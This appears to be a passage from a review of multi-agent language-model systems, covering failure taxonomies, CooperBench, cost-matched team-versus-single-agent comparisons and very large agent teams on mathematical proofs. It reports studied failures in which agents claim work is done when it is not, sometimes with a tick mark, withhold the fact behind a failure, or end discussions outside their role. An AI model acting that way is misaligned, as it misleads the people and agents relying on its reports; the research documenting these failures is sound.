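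One example of withheld information comes from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps. A supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in and gave it an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username must be a phone number, but reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why and gave up after several more attempts. As in Chu and Shen's experiment with connector types, one agent passed on a conclusion when the other needed the fact behind it. The trace also counts as a failure to ask for clarification, so one missing message can lead to two failure labels.

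The verification example is a chess program, again by ChatDev. The agents that verified it checked that the code compiled, but no agent tested it against the rules of chess. The finished game contained errors that a few moves would have exposed, such as accepting malformed input. ChatDev has a reviewer and a tester, so the team had the right roles to catch these errors, but their checks were not thorough enough.

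### Changing ChatDev's roles and checks

Cemri and colleagues tested their view of the cause by changing ChatDev's organisation while still using GPT-4o. In the original version, the agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. The researchers first rewrote the role prompts so that each agent kept to its place in the hierarchy and only the superior could end a discussion.

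ChatDev normally moves through its phases once. With the second change, the work goes back for revision until the chief technology officer confirms that the team has dealt with every review comment, or until the team reaches a maximum number of rounds.

| ChatDev with GPT-4o | 32 requests for whole programs | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Clearer role prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% |
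| Loop until the review is satisfied | 40.6% | 91.5% |

On the whole-program tasks, the number of correct programs rose from 8 to 11 and then 13 out of 32. The gain is encouraging, but chance alone could produce a difference of that size. Scores on HumanEval, whose exercises are precisely specified, barely changed. Even the best version failed on more than half of the program requests. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that small repairs are not enough and that teams need deeper redesign, but a limit in the model would explain the result just as well.

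The loop also gives the team more attempts, and so probably more computation. A single agent could use the same loop, just as it could use MetaGPT's test runs, so the gain is weak evidence for any particular division of responsibilities.

A second experiment shows the role of the model more clearly. Cemri and colleagues tested modified versions of a team built with AG2, a framework that grew out of AutoGen, on school mathematics problems. One version had a better prompt, and another divided the work among a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

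| AG2 on mathematics problems | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Better prompt | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Solver, programmer and verifier | 85.50% | 88.83% |

Reorganising the work into three roles added less than one point with GPT-4 and more than four with GPT-4o. The better prompt did at least as well as the new roles with both models.

### Whether organisation is at fault

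There is stronger evidence than these two experiments that organisation matters. When Mieczkowski and colleagues ran MetaGPT on two modern models, it did much worse than a team that could revise its plan, so a badly organised team can waste a good model's ability.

MAST does not show whether dividing the work caused the failures, because Cemri and colleagues did not label single agents on the same tasks. The tested teams failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, measured on different benchmarks, and a single agent might have failed just as often.

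Most of the failure modes can occur with a single agent. It can repeat steps, lose track of its history, stop too soon, drift from the task or check its work badly. It can also take a different action from the one it chose in its reasoning, which is the second most common failure in the table. Only four modes clearly concern how an agent deals with others: stepping outside a role, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification. Together these make up about 11% of the failures, and a single agent can also fail in the last way by not asking the user.

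Teamwork may cause more than that 11% of the failures. When work passes between agents, an agent may be more likely to repeat a step because it cannot see that another agent has already done it. A team may also have no agent that knows whether the whole job is finished. To measure how much teamwork adds, researchers would have to run a single agent on the same tasks and label its traces in the same way.

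Applying the MAST labels to more teams shows how far the categories carry over, although it cannot supply the missing control. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to teams that learn their communication pattern through training, with the newer open models GPT-oss-20B and Qwen3-30B. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents estimate probabilities for prediction markets, and the failures depend on how the agents are arranged. When agents criticised one another, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In a chain, later agents committed to a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Both failures match MAST categories, but a third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on the middle of the range, did not fit cleanly.

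These cases support the claim that a team's structure affects how it typically fails. The paper suggests that a designer might predict the likely failure from the structure alone, but three case studies are not enough to establish this.

### Failures that the taxonomy misses

The frameworks in MAST's dataset run for a benchmark and then stop, but people who build and maintain such systems meet other problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and GitHub and sorted them into 65 types. Types with no counterpart in MAST accounted for 63% of the GitHub cases and 67% of the cases from papers. In a case-by-case review of 50 failures, the researchers judged that MAST could not express 39, while their mapping by type had given 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases, so the exact share is uncertain. MAST still describes coordination failures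 in finer detail.

Format errors are one kind of failure not included in the fourteen modes. Many teams require each agent to reply in a fixed format so that a program can pass the reply on. If an agent leaves out a bracket or adds a sentence before the expected answer, the program may reject the reply or pass on the wrong part, even when the agent's reasoning is sound.

In their MASLab comparison, Huang and colleagues found that format errors accounted for more than half of AgentVerse's failures on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The model had only 14 billion parameters, and small models follow formats less reliably.

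Both the model and the organisation contribute to these failures. A stronger model would keep to the format more often, and a more tolerant program would accept more of the replies. But each additional agent that must reply in a fixed form gives the team another chance to fail. If each reply is valid 98% of the time and a task needs 20 replies, all of them are valid in only 67% of runs, unless the system can ask for a corrected reply. A single agent that answers in plain text has far fewer chances to fail this way. Yang and colleagues' strict forms had the same problem.

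*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the MAST list to agents that act for different people and keep their information private. It adds failures that can occur only when interests are separate, and an act that is loyal to one person can count as a failure towards another. It also drops lost history, restarted conversations and repeated steps, on the grounds that they presuppose a shared process. These three modes account for a fifth of the failures in the original dataset. Dropping repeated steps seems too strict, since an agent working alone can also repeat steps.

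### Two programmers and one code base

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a single-agent control. It gives coding agents 652 tasks based on twelve open-source projects. Each task consists of two compatible features that usually touch the same code, and either one agent builds both or two agents build one each. On average a feature needs only about 52 changed lines in one or two files, so the tasks test whether agents can combine their work more than whether they can program.

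The two agents have separate copies of the project and can't see each other's feature description or code, but they can message each other at any time. At the end, a script merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. If a standard merge fails, a small model resolves trivial conflicts, such as formatting differences, so that they don't count as failures of teamwork.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Relative loss |
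|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

Every model did worse as a pair of agents than alone, although each agent in the pair had only half the work. Programming skill did not prevent the drop. MiniMax-M2, a middling programmer, dropped the most, while the weakest model dropped the least, partly because it already did poorly alone.

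Letting agents communicate did not raise their success rate. Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, yet pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded on 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could communicate. Averaged over the five models, pairs that could not communicate succeeded half a percentage point more often.

The messages did help agents avoid conflicting changes. With GPT-5, the share of tasks that succeeded after an ordinary merge rose from 13.9% to 20.4%. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message, compared with 51.5% of other runs. But the clean-up step could remove most of those conflicts, and the remaining problem was code that merged without conflicts but did the wrong thing.

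In one task, two agents worked on Jinja, a Python template library, extending a function that sorts items into groups. One had to add an option, off by default, for treating "CA" and "ca" as different. The other had to add an option for reversing the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The second agent added both options to its copy and reported that the case-sensitivity option was on by default. Its partner had stated the correct setting earlier, but neither agent noticed the contradiction, and the task failed.

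Khatua and colleagues closely read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, sometimes after reporting it done with a tick mark. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate at all, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered. With only 50 runs, these percentages are rough. Better messages would not have prevented the largest group of failures, because the partner received the information but did not act on it, as happened with many agents in *Silo-Bench*.

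The researchers suspect that training contributes to this. Models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which makes sense with a user who may be trying to mislead them. But an agent that cannot open its partner's files has only the partner's claims to go on. The researchers recommend messages that the partner can rely on without seeing the code, for instance by including the exact line that defines a function.

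Some successful pairs of agents divided the work without being told to, but this was rare. They agreed on who would handle which part, both confirmed the agreement, and they named the exact lines each could edit. Prompts that required this, with explicit rules about line ranges and a final status report, improved results only marginally.

### What a better model and a better arrangement change

The loss in CooperBench could arise because the tasks do not suit two workers. The later conference version by Khatua and colleagues includes a human comparison to address this. Pairs of human developers solved nine tasks out of ten under the same constraints, while agents solved about three. The conference version also reports results for only the tasks on which each agent could build its own feature alone, and the best models still failed on about half of them.

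That second result probably overstates somewhat how much coordination hurts performance. An agent that built a feature once may not manage it again. If it succeeds on 85% of repeat attempts, both agents succeed in only 72% of pairs, even without any misunderstanding. But this would explain the whole effect only if the repeat rate were as low as 70%, and it would not explain the human result.

On 46 tasks, adding agents lowered the success rate from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If agents succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were well below these, although the sample is small.

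Better models lose less performance as a team grows. In *CoCoBench* (2026), models plan physical tasks that several agents carry out together. The average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable, while the small model InternVL3.5-8B dropped from 16.9% to 7.7%. This suggests that organisation is not the only cause of failure, since the tasks and the set of basic actions were the same for every model.

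A better model does not remove the problem, however, and how the agents are organised matters a great deal. *Relic* (2026) compares three ways of running Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 CooperBench tasks. One agent working alone solved 26, and a pair in the benchmark's standard setup solved 13. A pair using Relic's own arrangement, in which each agent owns a feature and neither leads, solved 28. Changing only how the two agents worked together therefore more than doubled their successes, which is the strongest support so far for the view of Cemri and colleagues that organisation can be at fault. But the reorganised pair solved only two more tasks than the single agent, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

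## Whether a team beats one agent given the same resources

Relic's reorganised pair solved two more tasks than a single agent, but a pair can easily cost twice as much to run. A developer who can afford two agents could instead let one agent work longer, run it twice and keep the better result, or pay for a stronger model. A team is worth building only if it beats these alternatives at the same cost, and whether it does depends on how researchers measure cost.

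### What counts as the same resources

Researchers can give a team and a single agent equal model calls, tokens, money or time. Each of these measures favors one side, because a team rereads more text than one agent does and can work on several things at once.

| What both sides get equally | What the measure overlooks | Who tends to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls or steps | How much a system reads and writes in each call | The system with longer calls |
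| Thinking tokens | Prompts, messages and final answers | Teams |
| All tokens written, including hidden reasoning | Everything the agents read | Teams |
| All tokens read and written | The low price of rereading cached text | One agent |
| Money | Differences in price between providers and over time | Depends on the prices |
| Running time | How many agents worked at once | Teams that work in parallel |

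Kim and colleagues' scaling study matched the maximum number of steps, while the question-answering experiment in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* matched thinking tokens. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a set of business and software tasks, gives one agent and each of four team systems the same limit of 5, 10 or 15 million total tokens read and written, depending on the task.

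*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) gives a reason not to count the tokens agents read when matching a team's budget to a single agent's. In its pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At that ratio, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens reads 57,000. Three agents that together write 1,000 tokens but each read all 57,000 use 172,000 in total. The team writes as much as the single agent, but if it were capped at the single agent's total of 58,000 tokens, it would have to stop after writing about 340.

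The experiment therefore caps only what the agents write. They share one budget, which also covers their messages to each other, so an agent with more work can use more of it. This favors teams more than dividing the budget into fixed shares, as Tran and Kiela did. If a team still fails to win, the failure is harder to blame on how the budget was allocated.

*PACE* (2026) has a formula for how a shared token limit shrinks as a team talks. Let B be the limit, K the number of agents, T the number of rounds and Cₖ the tokens taken up by agent k's instructions and message history. Each call then has

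B_eff = max(0, (B − (C₁ + … + C_K)) / (K × T))

tokens left for reasoning. With a limit of 10,000 tokens and 800 tokens of instructions and history per agent, a single agent that answers once can reason for 9,200 tokens. Three agents that each speak twice have 7,600 tokens between them, or about 1,270 per call. The team loses only a sixth of its total reasoning, but it has to reason in pieces a seventh as long. This may do little harm when the task falls into small parts. It probably does more when the task needs one long argument.

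*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. A chain with L handoffs costs about

(L + 1)x + 2mL

tokens, where x is what each agent spends on its own work and m is the length of a message. The Snake team of planner, programmer and reviewer has two handoffs. If each agent spends 2,000 tokens and each message has 500, the team costs 3 × 2,000 + 2 × 500 × 2 = 8,000 tokens. The paper compares a team with the best single agent at the same total cost, which here means an agent that can use 8,000 tokens in whatever way works best.

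Another approach is to divide each system's score by the thousands of tokens it used, as *CuriousTogether* (2026) does in a study of agents prompted to be curious. By this measure, a single agent did best on two question-answering tests, and teams did best at writing stories and reducing stereotypes. However, a poor system can win on such a ratio by using few tokens. *AgentBalance* (2025) instead measures performance at four cost limits and four time limits, which gives a curve for each system and shows where one overtakes another.

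Even with carefully matched resources, a comparison between a team and a single agent is unreliable if they do different tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens on average as team runs, while the team runs took longest. But the single agents worked mostly on the kind of task that uses the most tokens, so these averages don't show whether a team would use fewer tokens on the same tasks.

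### Six team designs on ten benchmarks

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchAgent, a framework that runs one agent and six existing team designs with the same model, GPT-4.1, and the same tool and scoring interfaces. The systems answered 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of reasoning, coding and tool use, three times each. The teams include CAMEL's role-playing pair and EvoAgent, which generates its agents automatically by a method modelled on evolution.

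The first column below gives the share of correct answers across all questions and runs. The other two are calculated from the token counts that Fu and colleagues recorded for each benchmark.

| System | Accuracy | Tokens, relative to one agent | Accuracy points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 1.27 | 2.7 |
| One agent | 76.7% | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 4.34 | 0.7 |
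| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 1.39 | 2.3 |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 0.33 | 8.9 |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 0.49 | 5.8 |

Only EvoAgent beat the single agent, by 3.05 points, and it did so in all three runs. The other five teams scored 1.71 to 8.76 points below the single agent. Nearly two-thirds of EvoAgent's extra correct answers came from one benchmark, a collection of reasoning puzzles called BBH. Without BBH, EvoAgent's lead shrinks to 1.2 points.

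The budgets were not equal. Fu and colleagues gave every run of their basic agent the same step limit, but a team design can make more or fewer calls. EvoAgent used 27% more tokens than the single agent, and the single agent might have closed the gap with the same number. CAMEL lost by eight points, but it was at a disadvantage because it used only a third as many tokens.

The ranking reverses in the last column, where CAMEL's accuracy per token is almost three times the single agent's, although CAMEL gave over 250 more wrong answers in each run of 3,302 questions. Whether the saved tokens justify the extra errors depends on how serious a wrong answer is. The single agent might also have used fewer tokens without losing much accuracy. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it used 78,000 tokens per question to reach 63%, while CAMEL used 3,600 and reached 55%. Fu and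 colleagues did not vary the step limit, so they have no result for a single agent that uses fewer tokens.

The averages also hide differences between tasks. All six teams beat the single agent on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, solving 72% to 76% compared with its 68.5%. All six did worse than the single agent on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions) and AIME (30 competition problems). On AIME the single agent averaged 49% and ChatEval 4%. ChatEval's respectable overall average depends on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where it beat the single agent by 22 points. Without IFEval, it would be five points behind the single agent while using about three and a half times the tokens.

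Fu and colleagues suggest investigating two possible causes of the losses. Calls may run into the step limit, or one agent's correct answer may be lost when the team combines its answers. The second fits Tran and Kiela's finding that a team's correct answer sometimes didn't appear in its final message.

They also ran all the systems once on GAIA. With GPT-4.1, the single agent answered 37.6% of questions correctly, while Jarvis, a team, answered 46.7% correctly and used fewer tokens. With Qwen3-32B, the single agent scored 30.9%, at least four points higher than every team. A team's advantage with one model may therefore not carry over to another.

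The highest GAIA score in the study came from a workflow that Claude Code assembled while it ran, with GPT-4.1 as the model. It answered 110 of 165 questions correctly (66.7%) and used about 53,000 tokens per question, compared with 460,000 for the single agent. But Claude Code is a different program, with its own way of batching tasks and limits on how long an agent may work. Fu and colleagues did not compare the team with a single agent on Claude Code, so the gain could come from the program as easily as from the additional agents.

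Two other results suggest that the program matters a lot. Huang and colleagues' simple single-agent loop, with the same model and questions, reached 46.1%, 8.5 points above BenchAgent's single agent and about the same as Jarvis. On GAIA's easiest questions, the Claude Code workflow got 32 of 53 right and BenchAgent's single agent got 31, but on the hardest, the workflow got 18 of 26 and no BenchAgent system got more than 7. The hardest questions usually need the most steps, so limits on an agent's running time would hurt most there.

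### Building whole applications

The best recent comparison with strong models is *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI. GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications from written specifications, alone and as teams. Browser agents then clicked through the finished applications to test them, and the score is the share of tests passed. These projects seem well suited to a team, since they split into a database, an interface and other parts, and mistakes where the parts meet lower the score.

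In the teams, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. It had short instructions to split the work into independent parts, delegate each one, then combine and check the results. Everything else was the same for the single agents. Vals AI also varied reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Model and effort | Score, one agent | Score, team | Cost per application, one agent | Cost per application, team | Minutes, one agent | Minutes, team |
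|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% | 84.9% | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% | 90.4% | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% | 91.2% | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% | 93.2% | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol at medium effort showed a statistically significant gain, of 7.3 points (95% interval 2.3 to 12.4). Its single agent scored 77.6%, so this gain is another exception to the 45% threshold above which Kim and colleagues expect teams to stop helping.

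Whether Sol's team is better than one agent depends on whether the user is limited by time or money. The team and the medium-effort single agent both took about 12 minutes, and the team scored 7.3 points higher. But a user with about three dollars to spend could instead pay for more reasoning by one agent. Vals AI did not test a single agent at exactly that price, but linear interpolation between Sol's two single-agent results gives 83.5% at $3.07. The team scored 84.9%, a difference too small to show which is better. This estimate for one agent is probably low, because the first extra dollars of reasoning usually help most.

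Changing the model was also a good use of the money. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, more than Sol's best team scored for twice the price. Using a team and maximum effort with Opus added 1.7 points but raised the cost to $122, about thirty times as much.

Most of the extra cost came from each subagent rereading the specification and its own working notes, even though this cached text has a low price. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and their lead read 17 million, compared with 55 million for a single Opus agent.

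The two models also ran their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began with a written specification of how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Opus had arrived at a procedure close to MetaGPT's. As is usual when work is divided by stage, its teams were slower, taking up to 2.3 times as long as the single agent.

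Vals AI ran each setup once, on one kind of software. A single Opus agent already passed nine tests out of ten, so a team had little room to improve on it. A team might help Opus more on larger projects.

### Organising the same agents in different ways

The gains in Lattimer and colleagues' *The New Science of Managing Agents* look much larger. Their system for proving mathematical results uses GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 8 of the problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a system organised in phases solved 18 (78%).

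Agents that work together tend to settle early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin, and stay there. The phased system addresses this weakness by making agents explore alternatives first and then having a team check each promising answer. This division of responsibilities by phase serves two of the purposes for which teams seem most suited, covering more ground and checking the result.

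It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the organisation. The three solve rates are reported without the computation each system used, and a system that pursues several approaches and assigns a team to each promising answer could easily use more than agents that work once and stop. If it did, the 43-point gain reflects both better management and more computation. Giving the independent agents more attempts until they had used as many tokens as the phased system would separate the two effects. The sample is also small, so the step from 8 problems to 13 could be chance, though the jump from 8 to 18 is unlikely to be.

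The gain of up to 13 points on the programming benchmark ProgramLab came from an experiment that held at least the number of agents fixed. The same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams, and the better structure depended on the task. One reason may be the number of pairs that can talk to each other, which is 45 in one group of ten but only 20 in two teams of five. With fewer pairs, agents have fewer messages to read but also fewer chances to pick up a useful discovery. Because both setups used ten agents, the experiment cannot show whether ten agents beat one.

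Park and colleagues use a better control for that question, comparing k agents that share a directory with the best result from k agents that work separately. Keeping the best of several attempts is one of the simplest ways to spend a larger budget without a team. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a group of communicating agents solved as many tasks as a set of separate agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with group size.

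The gains also appeared on open-ended problems with a clear score. When packing irregular shapes into as little space as possible, four communicating Claude Opus 4.6 agents scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate agents and 0.894 for the best earlier result. In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with high accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution.

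These are some of the strongest results for teams over the same number of separate agents, and they involve no assigned roles. Teams can benefit this way without dividing responsibilities, because one agent's breakthrough saves the others the work of finding it, and they can see immediately from the score that it is a breakthrough.

### From job titles to a lead agent

CAMEL and MetaGPT gave their agents fixed job titles in 2023. By October 2026, according to Vals AI, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered built-in teams in which a lead agent creates subagents and combines their results.

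An influential example is the research assistant that Anthropic described in June 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. It outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked for the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the lead agent split the companies among its subagents and found the answers. The single agent searched one company after another and failed.

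Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the number of tokens the team could use. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, Anthropic found that token use accounted for 80% of the variance in performance. The test therefore did not compare the team and the single agent at equal token use. If the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent, as in Anthropic's general usage data, its performance per token was about half as high.

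But a single agent cannot always use four times as many tokens, because its context window fills up. A team whose agents have separate windows can use more tokens than one agent can hold at once, which is an advantage on questions that require reading hundreds of pages. The team is worth the cost only when the answer is valuable enough and the task consists of many separate searches.

Sixteen months later, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advised companies to merge many of their subagents back into one agent. In comparisons across several business customers, a single agent with skills (sets of instructions it loads only when needed) often did better than both a team of subagents and a single agent with one enormous prompt. It was often cheaper and faster as well.

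The article describes a typical overbuilt design, with a classifier for user intent, a fixed sequence of reasoning steps, separate branches for different groups of users, and an orchestrator with several agents on top. Anthropic's reviewers often found that a current model no longer needed most of this, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the work. In another case, a customer-facing agent had a dozen specialist subagents, which made it slow and its tone hard to keep consistent.

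Companies often end up with such designs because each department builds its own subagent, so the team of agents matches the organisation chart. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the article, lists the resulting problems. Details disappear at each handoff, subagents overlap because nobody is responsible for the whole, and departments add rules to the shared prompt until the rules contradict each other. Each department also measures only its own part. A customer that went back to one agent measured roughly twice the speed.

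This advice comes from experience, and the customers are anonymous. The failures it describes are partly the companies' fault, so a better-run project might avoid them. Still, Anthropic earns money from the tokens its customers use, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of a cheaper design.

Anthropic still recommends subagents for independent checking, for parallel work in fresh contexts, and for giving agents different permissions. It also advises companies to add them when a crowded context measurably harms one agent's work, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or faces conflicting instructions. These reasons do not include giving an agent a human job title such as "planner" or "product manager".

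A set of skills can do much of what a role prompt does. In the Snake example, one agent could load procedures for planning, programming and reviewing in turn, and keep its whole history. It would get the expert procedure that helped GPT-4o mini so much in the experiment by Orogat and colleagues, without any handoffs. But it would lose the reviewer's fresh view, which is one reason to keep a separate reviewer even when one agent does both the planning and the programming.

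### Thousands of agents

At the other extreme, AI companies have run very large teams on mathematical problems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team at Anthropic, with one lead agent and 999 helpers, that wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

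The helpers differed only in the tasks they took on. The lead split the problem and assigned the parts, and the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. Earlier attempts by Claude agents had failed because they lost track of the state of the project.

Formal proofs suit a team of agents unusually well. A large proof consists of smaller statements, and an agent can use one knowing only its content and that it has been proved, so a handoff loses nothing that matters. Lean also catches every invalid step, so the team does not depend on a reviewer that may make the same mistakes as the author.

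Anthropic compares the new team with its own earlier team of dozens of agents, which needed a researcher's direction, 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens in September. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. But it ran on a newer model and started with 47 proved statements from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove on the way. The drop in tokens therefore cannot be credited to how the team was organised.

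No single agent tried the same task, clearly because of the time it would take. If all 1,000 agents worked the whole time, they put in 28,700 agent-hours, which would take one agent more than three years. For work this large, only a team can finish soon, whether or not it uses tokens efficiently.

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is larger still. The problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, concerns the equations that describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions to these equations can develop a singularity, a point at which they break down, in a finite time. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours.

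That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. The result shows that a system of this size can solve a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. But it is one success without a control, so it does not show how much the agents gained from working together. The model may have been strong enough to solve the problem in a few hundred separate attempts. A useful control would be 10,000 copies of the same model working on the problem for 88 hours without exchanging messages. Since they would have the same computing power and time, any difference in the result would come from cooperation.
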